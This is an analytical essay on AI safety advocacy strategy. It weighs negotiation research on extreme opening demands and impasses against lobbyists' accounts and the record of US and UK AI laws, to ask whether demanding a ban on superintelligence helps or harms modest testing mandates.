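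AI groups have already had to deal with this risk. According to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over a threat reportedly made by an activist who was said to belong to the protest group Stop AI. Stop AI and PauseAI both issued statements condemning violence. PauseAI had not made the threat, but it evidently feared that the public would connect it with the activist.

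### The missing AI experiment

No published experiment appears to have compared support for modest AI rules between people who were first shown a demand for an AI ban and people who were not.

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) reports a survey that measured support for slowing AI development and for banning advanced AI on separate scales. This can show whether the same people favour both, but not whether hearing about a ban changes anyone's view of a slowdown. In a pilot study by Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, participants spent about three minutes on material explaining catastrophic risks, and 80% then said they had become more supportive of federal regulation. The pilot therefore tested the effect of a warning rather than a demand for a ban. Self-reported changes of mind are also weak evidence, especially when participants can guess what the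 researcher hopes to hear.

The closest evidence is a poll of 1,007 likely voters, reported in *The AI Safety Majority* by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group. The institute had respondents choose between pairs of policies. It recruited them from opt-in online panels, according to its *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026).

| Choice offered | Chose the stricter policy | Chose the looser policy |
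|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% |
| A ban on more powerful systems or mandatory standards | 21% | 66% |
| A temporary ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% |

Support for standards was lower when the alternative was a ban than when it was no regulation, but that isn't evidence of assimilation, because a voter who wants a ban will choose standards over no regulation and a ban over standards without changing her mind about either. To detect contrast or assimilation, the pollsters would have needed to ask everyone the same question about standards after telling only half of them about a ban.

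The poll does raise a different problem for the tactic. If voters already prefer mandatory standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, demanding a ban can do little to make standards more popular. Question wording may explain part of that lead, but it would have to be very misleading to explain most of it. Something other than public opinion is probably keeping testing mandates from passing, so a radical flank that wins moderates slightly more public support would be persuading the wrong people.

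The missing experiment would need many participants but would still be cheap by the standards of political campaigns. An 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.14 standard deviations requires about 800 people in each group, and an effect half that size requires about 3,200. Participants would read about a peaceful organisation that wants to ban superintelligence, one that wants something milder, or neither, and then say whether they support a particular testing bill. Researchers could ask some participants a week later and show others an opponent's claim that testing leads to a ban. This would show whether any benefit remains under those conditions, which Simpson and colleagues left out.

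## When an extreme demand ends the negotiation

A demand for a ban can make testing look mild, but only to lawmakers who keep discussing AI rules. Some may find the demand so unreasonable that they no longer want to deal with the people who made it. Researchers call a negotiation that ends without agreement an *impasse*. When negotiations over a bill end that way, developers keep building models under the state rules already in force.

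The large average gains from ambitious opening offers leave this outcome out, because nobody can measure the price of a sale that never happened.

### How offence turns into an impasse

An extreme offer can end talks even when both sides would gain from an agreement. The recipient compares it with what she expected, decides that the other side is being unreasonable and gets angry. She may then prefer punishing the other side to taking a deal that would leave her better off. *Negotiation Impasses* (Schweinsberg, Thau and Pillutla, 2022) gives an example from *ultimatum games*, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and both get nothing if the other refuses. An extreme proposal can provoke the second player to refuse out of spite, even though she loses her share.

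Schweinsberg, Pillutla and two other colleagues had earlier tested this idea in two experiments, reported in *Starting high and ending with nothing* (2012). Extreme first offers offended recipients and caused some to walk away. When talks continued, an extreme offer could still pull counteroffers and the final terms towards it.

Powerful and weak negotiators took equal offence, but surprisingly it was the weak ones who walked away. A senator has much more power than a campaign group, and so might keep talking despite the insult. But a senator can also drop the subject and work on something else, and Schweinsberg and colleagues report that attractive alternatives generally make people readier to leave. They also describe an experiment in which weak negotiators who behaved dominantly reached more impasses, especially if the other side had a good alternative. A group with no votes that demands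 a ban from a busy senator looks more like that case.

*Too precise to pursue*, by Lee, Loschelder and colleagues, distinguishes two ways in which an opening offer discourages people from negotiating at all. An extreme offer offends them, while a very precise one makes the person offering seem inflexible. This complicates the earlier advice about compute thresholds, because exact figures make stronger anchors than round ones but may also deter opponents from negotiating. Leicht describes a similar refusal by Democratic moderates to engage with the data centre moratorium.

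### Opponents who hardly move

In *A Deep Dive Into Distributive Concession Making and the Likelihood of Impasses* (2023), Mertes, Kunz and Hüffmeier kept the opening offers the same and varied what came next. They had 173 people in Germany, most of them students, negotiate the purchase of a pharmaceutical factory in an online chat. The buyer could build a new factory for €30 million and the seller had another offer of €12 million, so any price in between suited both. The buyer opened at €11 million and the seller at €31 million, each €1 million outside that range.

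The seller was an experimenter following a script. Whenever the buyer raised her offer, the seller lowered the price by either the same amount or a quarter as much.

| Seller's concessions over six rounds | Talks that ended in impasse |
|---|---|
| Matched the buyer's throughout | 14.0% (6 of 43) |
| Matched for three rounds, then a quarter | 30.2% (13 of 43) |
| A quarter for three rounds, then matched | 32.6% (14 of 43) |
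| A quarter throughout | 68.2% (30 of 44) |

The seller never broke off the talks, so every impasse was the buyer's choice, and often an expensive one. If both sides had kept negotiating until their offers met, a buyer facing the least generous seller would have paid about €27 million. That is €6 million more than with matched concessions, but still €3 million less than a new factory. Buyers who received small concessions grew angrier and came to doubt that the seller wanted a deal. The anger and doubt faded when the seller began to match concessions halfway through.

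When the seller opened with an offer beyond the buyer's limit but then moved as far as the buyer did, 86% of talks still succeeded. That helps the case for a campaigner who demands a ban as a tactic and then comes down quickly to a testing mandate. It weakens the case for a campaigner who sincerely wants the ban, because she has little room to come down and may look as if she doesn't want an agreement. Softening late helped only partly. Talks failed more than twice as often when the seller started hard and then matched concessions as when the seller matched them throughout, though this comparison is based on only 14 and 6 impasses.

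### The size of the risk

Across 13 measurements from seven studies, Petrowsky and colleagues found that ambitious openings reduced the chance of a deal on average, with an effect of g = −0.42 (95% interval −0.73 to −0.11). None of their seven checks found publication bias in these results, unlike in the results on gains from ambitious offers, but with so few studies the checks could easily miss it. All seven studies involved negotiations over a single issue, usually price, so they are a poor match for a bill with dozens of clauses.

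The team's own two experiments partly fill that gap. Buyers in the factory sale and in the café sale, which had several terms to settle, estimated before bargaining how likely the talks were to fail. Each one-step rise in the seller's opening offer lowered the expected chance of a deal by 0.40 standard deviations for the factory and 0.34 for the café, a difference that could be due to chance. Having more terms to trade therefore did not clearly make an extreme opening safer, although these were buyers' predictions, not actual walkouts.

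Anger was the largest measured factor in the pessimism. It accounted for 42% of what the measured processes could explain about the expected chance of a deal in the factory sale, and 52% in the café sale. Finding the seller unpleasant ranked second in the café sale and third in the factory sale. The seller's apparent power accounted for less than 2% in both, though it had done much to raise final counteroffers for the factory. So a demand that makes a negotiator look strong may improve the terms without making the other side more willing to keep negotiating.

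Petrowsky and colleagues asked about anger only after the bargaining, when the seller had already refused up to four counteroffers. Some of the anger may have come from those refusals, or from buyers already expecting the talks to fail. Still, the 2012 experiments and the German factory sale, which used different methods, also point to offence or anger.

### When an anchor is worth the risk

An ambitious demand pays off on average only if it improves the deal by more than it reduces the chance of getting one. If *p* is the chance of a deal after a moderate demand and *V* is what that deal is worth, the moderate demand is worth *p* × *V*. The ambitious demand has its own chance, *p′*, and value, *V′*. It is better only if

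p′ × V′ > p × V, or V′ / V > p / p′

The conversion from the evidence on door-in-the-face turns −0.42 into an odds ratio of e^(−0.42π/√3), or about 0.47. In other words, the ambitious demand roughly halves the odds of a deal. The break-even improvement is then a straight line:

V′ / V = 2.14 − 1.14p

The table below applies this to four starting chances. It shows what laboratory effects would imply and does not forecast any bill's chances. Petrowsky and colleagues did not make these conversions, but the last column uses the ends of their 95% interval.

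| Chance of a deal after a moderate demand | Chance after an ambitious demand | How many times as much the deal must be worth | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 65% | 1.2 | 1.0 to 1.6 |
| 40% | 24% | 1.7 | 1.1 to 2.7 |
| 20% | 10% | 1.9 | 1.2 to 3.2 |
| 5% | 2.4% | 2.1 | 1.2 to 3.6 |

If an ambitious demand halves the odds of a deal, it reduces the chance proportionally more when that chance is already low. Halving the odds lowers an 80% chance, or odds of four to one, to about 67%, but it nearly halves a chance of 20% or less. Most bills start with a low chance of passing, so an ambitious demand would have to win a law nearly twice as good to be worth making.

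In the Israeli plant sale, buyers who made extreme opening offers saved an average of 5.1 million shekels compared with the cost of building a new plant, while the others saved 3.5 million. The deal was therefore worth about 1.46 times as much to the aggressive buyers. By the formula, that gain justifies the average risk only when the chance of a deal starts above 60%. An extreme demand would be worth the risk for a nearly finished committee compromise, but not for a bill that has a 20% chance.

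The same researchers went on to study negotiators who used the tactic in market settings, where people could deal with one another more freely. *Buyers, Maybe Moving Second Is Not That Bad After All*, a later article on first offers, reports that these negotiators made lower overall profits because their negotiations took longer and more of them failed. These results show the break-even problem in practice.

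Even when a bill has only a 5% chance of passing, an extreme demand is worthwhile only if it would win a much stronger law. A campaigner might think she has little to lose, because the demand lowers the chance by less than three percentage points. But a stronger law helps only if it passes, so the expected gain is small too. If an ordinary testing mandate would cut the risk of catastrophe by five percentage points, the stronger mandate would have to cut it by more than ten to make up for the lower chance of passing.

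An impasse does less harm than the table suggests, partly because advocates can reintroduce a failed bill. Suppose they get three attempts, each with a 20% chance of success after a moderate demand or 10.4% after an ambitious one. The chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 49% with moderate demands and 28% with ambitious ones, so the break-even improvement falls from 1.9 to 1.7. Part of the harm is then delay, which matters more to people who think there is little time left.

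The value of a deal also depends on how much it improves on what would happen without one. If a federal bill failed, Connecticut's AI law would still stand. A weak federal law that overrode stronger state laws could be worse than no deal, in which case advocates should welcome an impasse. An impasse would also disappoint trade groups that want a single set of national rules, which gives them a reason to return to negotiations.

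The biggest doubt is whether a senator would react to a demand for a ban the way a buyer reacts to a high price. The same doubt applied to the gains from anchoring, so it would be unfair to discount the gains but accept the harms. However, anchoring needs the two proposals to share a scale, which a ban and a testing mandate may not, while people can take offence at a demand without one.

### Bargaining outside the laboratory

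*Understanding the first-offer conundrum* (2023) found that lower opening bids on eBay reduced the sale price at a steady rate, but the risk of an impasse rose and fell unevenly. Some bids therefore anchored the price well without adding much risk, which let the researchers work out the best opening bids. A campaign group can't work out its best opening demand this way, because it has no record of millions of earlier bans.

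Impasses are also common outside experiments. Schweinsberg and colleagues cite an analysis in which 55% of 25 million eBay negotiations ended without a deal, and 29% of the people in their own survey said their latest negotiation had ended that way. Laboratory tasks push people towards agreement. The team searched more than 175 teaching exercises and found 3,055 uses of words such as "agree" and "deal", but only 232 uses of words for an impasse.

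The exercises also leave more room for a deal than many real negotiations do. The range of prices acceptable to both sides is 72% to 100% in one popular factory exercise, compared with about 5% in car purchases. An ambitious offer that fits easily within a wide range is likely to fall outside a narrow one. The range of outcomes acceptable to both developers and ban advocates may be very narrow, or may not exist.

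Disputes over teachers' pay are closer to public policy. In research that Schweinsberg and colleagues review, unions compared their demands with salaries in the best-paid districts, while school boards looked at districts that paid less. These self-serving comparisons widened the gap between the two sides and led to impasses. Similarly, a safety group can compare AI with nuclear power while a developer compares it with ordinary software, and each will then think its own proposal is moderate. A group can therefore offend the other side without deliberately using any tactic.

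Moral commitments create a different difficulty. Schweinsberg and colleagues describe work by Jeremy Ginges and others, who asked people such as Israeli settlers and Palestinian refugees to judge possible peace deals. Adding money helps in ordinary bargaining, but it backfired when a deal involved *sacred values*, which are things people refuse to trade for material gain. Participants felt insulted by the suggestion that they would make such a trade. Someone who sees a ban as a duty to future generations might react the same way to an offer of research funding in exchange for silence. The participants were judging proposals rather than negotiating a treaty, but the proposals concerned a conflict they were part of.

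Ban campaigns also make their demands in public. Thomas Schelling argued in 1956 that a negotiator can gain by committing herself to an extreme position, because the other side must then accept it or go without a deal. But the other side may choose to go without. A group with a mailing list as large as ControlAI's would find it hard to back down quietly, which would make its commitment more believable but also make an impasse more likely.

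A huge claim can shift a judge's verdict, but court cases are a poor guide to the main risk of demanding an AI ban, which is that the other side does nothing. A judge has to decide the case however much the claimant asks for, and the figure may influence her even if she finds it absurd. Congress can ignore a demand it finds absurd, because no rule makes it vote on a testing mandate.

For the same reason, direct studies of lawmaking would be more useful than further sales exercises. Petrowsky and colleagues recommend that research on first offers turn next to real settings, including political and climate negotiations.

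### What remains of the relationship

Even a successful negotiation can leave the other side resentful. Across 41 effects from 15 studies, Petrowsky and colleagues found that ambitious offers left recipients less satisfied with the outcome, the process or the relationship (g = −0.40). Only one of seven bias checks changed this figure, to −0.34. By the team's conversion, about 59 in 100 negotiators would be less satisfied as a result. The harm looked smaller when the talks offered room for trade-offs (−0.16) than when one side's gain was the other's loss (−0.49), but only four studies covered talks with trade-offs, and the difference could be chance.

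This damage matters to a safety group because it keeps returning to the same congressional offices. In the Israeli research, people who had faced an extreme opening offer were less willing to negotiate with the same person again, according to *Buyers, Maybe Moving Second Is Not That Bad After All*. A testing law also needs some cooperation from developers after it passes, because they know their own models best. A firm that feels cheated could do the least that the law allows. Schweinsberg and colleagues warn that a poor agreement can end in litigation or sabotage, which may be worse than having no deal.

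Good relations give some protection against an impasse. People forgive more from someone they know, and displays of anger cause fewer impasses once negotiators have built a relationship. In one set of experiments, making the first offer later in the talks also led to fewer impasses, because the two sides had exchanged more information by then. An advocate could apply this by privately asking a senator about their worries before proposing anything, but not if the senator's office has already read her group's demand for a ban in the newspaper.

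### Dealing with somebody else

Nearly all this evidence comes from negotiations between two people who can deal only with each other, so if one leaves, there is no deal. A senator who refuses to meet PauseAI can still meet a think tank that supports testing, and one who dislikes Sanders can negotiate with Trahan. The talks then fail only for the group that made the demand, and the testing bill may go on without it. This is the best reply to the break-even calculation, and it is a good one when the group had little access to begin with, because the group loses nothing when it is refused a meeting it would never have gotten.

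The reply is weaker if the person making the demand is needed for the deal. Suppose Democrats held 56 Senate seats. A testing bill with all their votes would need four Republicans to reach 60, but it would need nine if five Democrats held out for a ban. Most supporters of a ban would probably vote for testing in the end, but their colleagues might have to spend time and make concessions to win them back.

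It also assumes that the senator's anger stays with the group that caused it. A senator who can't tell AI safety groups apart may turn them all away. If keeping the groups separate halved the laboratory effect, a bill's chance would fall from 20% to about 15% instead of 10%, and the law would have to be worth 1.4 times as much to make up for the drop. The chance would stay at 20% only if the separation were complete.

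Some senators who walk away would have rejected any deal. Schweinsberg and colleagues call an impasse *forced* when only one side sees a benefit in it, and people in their survey put 39% of failed negotiations in that group. A senator who prefers the existing rules can cite the ban as his reason for opposing testing, but he would have found another reason without it. Demanding a ban therefore hurts the testing bill's chances only with senators who were undecided and might have agreed to something.

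## What people who deal with lawmakers report

Advocates who regularly meet legislators should have some idea whether demanding a ban drives away the undecided ones. Their accounts conflict, partly because some told lawmakers that AI could kill everyone, while others asked for a law to stop companies from building it. A legislator may be happy to discuss the danger and still refuse to support the law.

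### An argument about small wins

In 2024 Trevor Levin, who helped choose which AI governance work the grant-maker Open Philanthropy funded, set off an online debate among people who work on AI policy. He thought many of them relied too much on the idea that bold demands widen the Overton window. In his view, the metaphor led them to overlook the risk that a bold demand can make the speaker, her allies and similar ideas look unreasonable. Policymakers have too little time to study most proposals, so he thought they judge them by whether the proposer seems credible and whether other people agree. He admitted that he knew of little systematic evidence on either side.

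He thought that effective groups in Washington mostly win something small that is good in itself, hard to reverse, and brings their ideal policy closer. One example was the farm lobby, which quietly makes friends with everybody and collects subsidies worth tens of billions of dollars. His example in AI was President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which included reporting requirements for advanced models. To use the reports, the government needed an office, legal authority and staff who could interpret them. A later government could expand all three, whereas advocates who had held out for the ideal law would have to create them from scratch.

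That example is weaker now because Biden's successor cancelled the order. Jason Green-Lowe, whose Center for AI Policy (CAIP) lobbied Congress for mandatory safety audits, cites the cancellation as a reason to concentrate on Congress, which rarely repeals its own laws. Officials may still use some of what they learned from the order, but it no longer has legal authority. Levin's argument therefore works better for small statutes than for small executive actions, although small statutes are harder to get.

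It is possible to get them, at least on duller subjects. An essay posted from Levin's forum account, tlevin, describes a policy worker's months of phoning state environmental departments to ask how they used flexible permits. The writer found the work "objectively soul-destroying" but credits it with an executive order, an enacted law and several other bills.

One person who disagreed with Levin had asked some 20 to 40 policymakers outside AI safety circles what annoyed them about meetings. None mentioned radical ideas. The nearest complaint was about groups that don't understand why something can't happen, for example because a committee has to approve it first. The person who asked them concluded that advocates ruin their reputations by being ignorant of procedure, explaining things badly or having nothing concrete to ask for. Opponents of regulation also have a strong incentive to call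 almost any rule radical, so an advocate who drops whatever those opponents call radical may end up with very little.

A count of zero among 20 to 40 people doesn't rule out that some policymakers object to radical ideas. Even if the sample were random, up to 7% of policymakers could object if the respondent asked 40 of them, or up to 14% if the respondent asked 20. The question also covered only meetings that had taken place, so it would miss offices that turn radical groups away by email.

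Levin replied that the two kinds of mistake go together. Amending existing export control law is a modest request and procedurally simple. A new agency to license training runs is a bigger request that needs far more from committees and budget-writers, so the person asking for it has more chances to look uninformed.

The two also disagreed about Eliezer Yudkowsky's *TIME* essay, which said that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. The respondent thought the essay had helped. Levin regularly heard people in Washington bring up "bombing datacenters". Sometimes this seemed to make a milder idea look reasonable, but sometimes they used it as evidence that people worried about AI want crazy things, and often as evidence that such people don't understand politics. He had therefore seen both contrast and assimilation, and thought the harm from assimilation outweighed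 the benefit from contrast. But he approved of the 2023 statement in which scientists and company leaders named extinction as a risk, and considered it different because it didn't call for anything drastic.

Another respondent, with long experience in Washington, questioned whether small wins are still available. Congress now passes few bills, and those that pass tend to be either transformative, like Obamacare, or huge packages it has to pass, like the periodic renewal of the aviation regulator. This seemed to favour large requests.

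The second kind of package supports Levin at least as well, because members add many small proposals to it. Several congressional offices invited CAIP to suggest AI safety measures for the annual defence and spending bills, and it submitted fifteen. A long bill also doesn't have to be strict. Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* mentions the Great American AI Act, a draft framework of nearly 270 pages that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released in June 2026. A framework that long has room for dozens of modest duties, while a ban on superintelligence could fit on one page.

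Sweeping proposals can also fail for reasons unrelated to how radical they are. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have far better access to lawmakers than any safety group, but Axios' *What AI CEOs still don't get about Washington* (2026) warned that their sweeping proposals might fail because Congress has a history of getting stuck on technology policy.

The two camps also disagree about how much time is left. Levin accepted that small wins are of little use if AI becomes catastrophic within about three years, because there would be no time to build on them. An advocate who expects that timeline should prefer even a 2% chance of passing the law she thinks would work. But he thought that with five years, she would do better to win a little in 2024 and a little more in 2026.

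### Blank stares and return invitations

In *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, Orpheus and hath discuss 50 to 70 meetings that Orpheus, then at the Center for AI Safety, held with congressional staff in May and June 2023. The staffers were curious and grateful to meet someone who would explain what a language model is. Orpheus had feared that they would laugh at talk of extinction, but many were worried about it too. These staffers had no plans to work on it but were glad that somebody else was.

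Orpheus proposed a licensing regime, which didn't seem to put people off. They asked to see a draft bill, but Orpheus didn't have one. About a tenth of the offices were considering AI legislation of their own. By the end, Orpheus knew roughly four staffers who cared a lot about extinction risk and could help advance a bill.

CAIP brought lawmakers a model bill that would require private audits of the most advanced AI systems and let a new government office block a release if the audit was inadequate. It held 406 congressional meetings in under two years. Green-Lowe wrote in 2025 that talk of banning or pausing superintelligence research tended to produce "blank stares and a rapid end to the meeting", while talk of mandatory audits led to return invitations, meetings with more senior staff and requests to edit or endorse lawmakers' own bills.

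This is the most direct testimony that a demand for a ban makes policymakers disengage, because the same organisation was visiting the same institution. It also suggests a practical difficulty with door-in-the-face, since the meeting might end before an advocate who opens with a ban can make the smaller request for audits.

The staffers in this account lost interest, whereas the buyers who faced extreme prices in negotiation experiments got angry. Lost interest is harder for an advocate to notice. Green-Lowe says even unwelcome groups can usually get a meeting or two with a junior employee, because humouring them is easier than offending them. So he judges an office's interest by whether senior staff attend and whether the office gets in touch again.

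His account also supports Levin's claim about consensus. One of the most common questions CAIP heard was what some other group thought of its policy, because most offices want to back only bills with a good chance of passing. An advocate who demands a ban can name few established groups that support it.

There are reasons to discount the comparison. Green-Lowe offers it as an impression rather than a count, and CAIP didn't campaign for a ban, so its staff had little practice arguing for one. He was also appealing for donations to keep CAIP open, and donors would be more likely to give if they thought it had found the most ambitious request that Congress would listen to. But he thought a global moratorium would probably protect people better than audits if anyone could enact and enforce it, so he had no wish to find that the idea was poorly received.

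### Grave claims and drastic requests

ControlAI wants a ban, but in Britain it began by asking for less. Its campaign statement cites the extinction warning by Nobel laureates, scientists and company heads, and adds that superintelligence would compromise national and global security. It then asks the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems, and doesn't mention a ban.

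The staffers and MPs who first saw the statement predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025) reports that one in three of the lawmakers ControlAI had met had signed by May 2025. More than 100 had signed by February 2026, according to García Martínez's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. The conversations focused on prohibition only as lawmakers came to understand the issue. Some MPs then called for a prohibition in debates and newspaper articles.

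This is good evidence that legislators will put their names to an alarming claim, but not that demanding a ban makes regulation look mild, because the request for regulation came first. If anything, the campaign resembles foot-in-the-door, asking for a signature first and support for a prohibition later. The first ten or so supporters were the hardest to win. After 40 or 50, supporters began introducing their colleagues, and meetings became easier to get. Levin was apparently right that lawmakers look for consensus, but a consensus can form around a frightening idea if someone patiently recruits the first supporters.

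Lawmakers also want something they can do. One parliamentarian interrupted a briefing to complain, "I can go home very aware and still not know what to do." A backbencher can't negotiate a treaty, but she can sign a statement, ask a minister a question or propose an amendment. In January 2026, Lord Fairfax told the House of Lords that superintelligence was "the most pressing issue facing humanity" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The question he had put down for debate was much milder, asking what the government was doing to keep advanced AI safe and controllable. He also thanked ControlAI for helping him prepare the speech, so his words aren't independent evidence of how peers see the issue.

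Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, thinks that advocates in Washington hide their real fears for no good reason. In Soares (2025), *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, he describes a dinner where he had encouraged the other guests to speak their minds to an elected official. The boldest concern they raised was that AI might help Iran make nuclear material. The official expressed more worry about superintelligence wiping out humanity, perhaps starting within three years.

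Soares is talking about naming the problem, which he thinks an advocate can do politely while working with a senator on whatever they agree about. But he would object to combining a grave claim with a very small request. He asks why people who really believed that everyone was going to die would propose a bill about annual reports. He thinks listeners notice the mismatch and become suspicious.

ControlAI's experience partly answers him, since more than 100 lawmakers accepted a statement that mentioned extinction and asked only for regulation. But "binding regulation" is vague, so each reader can imagine rules that match the danger. Someone who warned of extinction and asked only for compute reporting would have to explain more fully why the request was so small. They could present reporting as groundwork for MIRI's off switch.

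Soares's own example is SB 1047, a California bill that he summarises as more or less a requirement to file annual safety reports. After the governor vetoed it, a friend of Soares who had helped write it concluded that it had been slightly too controversial, while Soares concluded that it had been too timid about extinction. He admits that the veto fits both views. A critic replied that a stricter bill would have been easier to attack, and couldn't see which opponents it would have won over. Soares answered that, as far as he remembered, he had expected a blunter bill to be less likely to pass but better for the public conversation. So he and his critic hardly differ on whether boldness helps a bill pass. Soares cares more about what people learn from the attempt, which may matter a great deal for a later ban but doesn't help anyone who wants a testing mandate now.

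The accounts are easier to compare when the danger and the request are in separate columns.

| Account | What lawmakers or staff heard about the danger | Request | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orpheus and hath, US, 2023 | Extinction and other global security risks, with little stress on loss of control | Licensing, without a draft bill | Curiosity, requests for a draft, about four well-placed allies |
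| Green-Lowe, US, to 2025 | Catastrophic risks | Ban or pause | Blank stares, short meetings |
| Green-Lowe, US, to 2025 | Catastrophic risks | Mandatory audits, with power to block a release | Return invitations, more senior staff |
| García Martínez, UK, 2024–26 | Extinction | Public support for binding regulation | More than 100 signatures |
| Soares, US, 2025 | Extinction | Endorsement of a book | Private praise from some members of Congress, no public endorsements |

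Audiences in several of these cases listened politely to the gravest claims, while the clearest rejection followed a drastic request. This pattern fits Levin's distinction between warning of extinction and demanding extreme action, but with so few cases, differences between the countries, dates and speakers could explain it just as well.

### From a warm meeting to a vote

These advocates all say that their meetings went well, but they also know why that proves little. Orpheus points out that congressional staff are supposed to be kind to visitors and don't tell them they have wasted anybody's time. One reader of the dialogue between Orpheus and hath added that offices hire many staffers for their skill at pretending to listen. García Martínez therefore counts only actions, such as signing the statement, introducing a colleague or offering to sponsor an event.

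Even the evidence from politicians' actions comes from a selected group. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* reports that about 48.5% of politicians signed after a meeting, but this leaves out everyone who never agreed to meet. About 59 (42%) of García Martínez's 140 first briefings were with MPs or their staff, and the House of Commons has 650 members. The MPs who accepted an invitation to hear about the dangers of AI were probably more interested in the subject than those who ignored the invitation, and a bill needs votes from both groups.

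ControlAI mostly met backbenchers and peers rather than ministers, and a government with a majority can usually ignore sympathetic backbenchers. According to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, the British government's technology department held nearly nine AI-related meetings with industry for every one with anyone else.

Soares reports that he and Yudkowsky emailed famous strangers about their book and got few replies, and that most elected officials declined to comment. But of about seven national security professionals they approached, five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one said they had no time. That is impressive for a book about extinction, but retired generals and former officials risk much less by praising a book than a senator does by supporting a ban.

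Most of these writers also had something to promote. Soares was asking readers to preorder the book, García Martínez works for ControlAI, and the people who assessed its outreach disclose that they belong to a community that collaborates with it. So their admissions of failure deserve more trust than their success stories. Soares, for example, writes that no member of Congress who praised the book privately would do so in public, though he wishes they would.

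Support among British lawmakers shrinks as the commitment grows. Fortune (2026) reported in July that more than 125 UK lawmakers backed a campaign to recognise superintelligence as a security threat. ControlAI's list had 125 signatories in May, but 32 of them sat in the Scottish, Welsh or Northern Irish legislatures, which can't vote on a bill at Westminster. The other 93 were split almost equally between the Lords and the Commons, so about 7% of MPs had signed. Only eleven MPs co-sponsored the amendment on emergency shutdown powers.

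The results in Canada are at an even earlier stage. One ControlAI employee met 100 Canadian lawmakers in about nine months, and in *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report*, Andrea credits the group's work with a series of parliamentary hearings there. The witnesses included ControlAI's own staff and other prominent campaigners. A hearing shows that a committee thought the subject was worth its time, but it doesn't commit any member to supporting a law.

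CAIP got closer to legislation than most groups. Three congressional offices accepted its edits to their bills, and three named it in press releases. None of the edited bills passed, which Green-Lowe blames on a historically unproductive Congress. He may be right, but neither his middle course nor anyone's demand for a ban had produced a federal law on the risks he cared about.

Signing a grave statement about AI can commit a politician to very little. When ControlAI began its campaign, Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, was the only sitting legislator in the world who had signed a statement on extinction risk from AI. In 2023 he said he was "freaked out" by advanced systems and called for regulation. A year later he was co-chairing the House task force on AI and said he was unconvinced that Congress had to crack down, according to *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the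 upper hand*. The article describes a lobbying campaign, led by IBM and Meta, that had caused key lawmakers to tone down their warnings. Lieu may also have changed his mind as he learned more. Either way, advocates of a testing mandate would have had to persuade him again.

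## What the sequence of AI demands and laws shows

Laws commit a government more than signed statements do, so they are a better test of whether demanding a ban works. If it does, the record since 2023 should show modest measures following demands for a ban. Supporters of those measures should contrast them with a ban, for instance by telling colleagues that a reporting rule is the reasonable alternative to a halt. The measures should also do better than similar ones in places where nobody has demanded a ban.

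The first prediction can easily come true by coincidence. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) counts over 1,200 AI bills in state legislatures in 2025, of which almost 150 became law, so an advocate who demanded a ban at any point that year would have seen some AI law pass soon afterwards. Confirming the second prediction would be stronger evidence, although a sponsor might rely on the comparison in private and leave it out of a press release. Confirming the third would be the most convincing, but the main demands for a pause or a ban were open letters available everywhere, so no state or country provides a clean comparison.

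Different kinds of AI law can still be roughly compared. Curl and Rozenshtein report that nearly all states now prohibit sexual deepfakes made without consent, and over half have rules on deceptive AI-generated campaign material. Frontier safety laws, which cover the most powerful models, exist in California, New York and Illinois. The deepfake laws spread without help from anyone demanding a ban on superintelligence, so modest AI laws can pass in large numbers without such a demand. This doesn't show that the demand held frontier laws back, because deepfakes also had visible victims and the laws against them had few rich opponents.

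### The pause letter and Biden's executive order

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks, published an open letter calling on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused. On 30 October President Biden signed an executive order that required developers to tell the government about training runs above 10²⁶ operations and share their safety test results, and required owners of very large computing clusters to report them. Compute reporting came seven months after the demand for a pause, as the first prediction requires.

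But the letter had also asked for oversight of highly capable systems and large pools of computing power, along with auditing and certification. The signatories made the large and small requests together, an approach that did little to increase agreement in the zoo experiment. The order doesn't mention a pause. It drew its reporting powers from the Defense Production Act, and the White House presented it as building on promises that AI companies had made that summer, including outside testing of models before release.

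Several other things could have led to Biden's executive order. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 eight days before the letter. In May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate committee that the government should consider licensing the most capable models. Licensing is a much stronger demand than reporting, so Altman's proposal could also have made reporting look mild. Biden's deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that a *Mission: Impossible* film with a rogue AI as its villain had added to the president's worries.

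The letter may still have mattered, because it drew worldwide coverage and made AI risk a normal subject for reporters to raise with officials. But those effects would have come from the alarm it raised rather than from its demand, and the extinction statement of May 2023, which demanded nothing drastic, could have produced them too.

The reporting rule lasted less than fifteen months. President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, and Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* lists several Biden-era directives revoked that month. Campaigners were still demanding a pause at the time. If their demand had made compute reporting look moderate to the new administration, the rule should have been somewhat harder to cancel.

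### California's two bills

SB 1047 was a California bill that would have made developers of the largest models take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. A year later, Newsom signed SB 53, another bill by Wiener.

| | SB 1047, vetoed 29 September 2024 | SB 53, signed 29 September 2025 |
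|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with the heaviest duties on those with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Safety plan | Write one, follow it and publish a redacted copy | Write one, follow it and publish it |
| Testing | Assess before release whether the model could cause critical harm | Publish summaries of the developer's own risk assessments |
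| Release | Forbidden if there is an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No such rule |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut the model down fully | No such rule |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None required |
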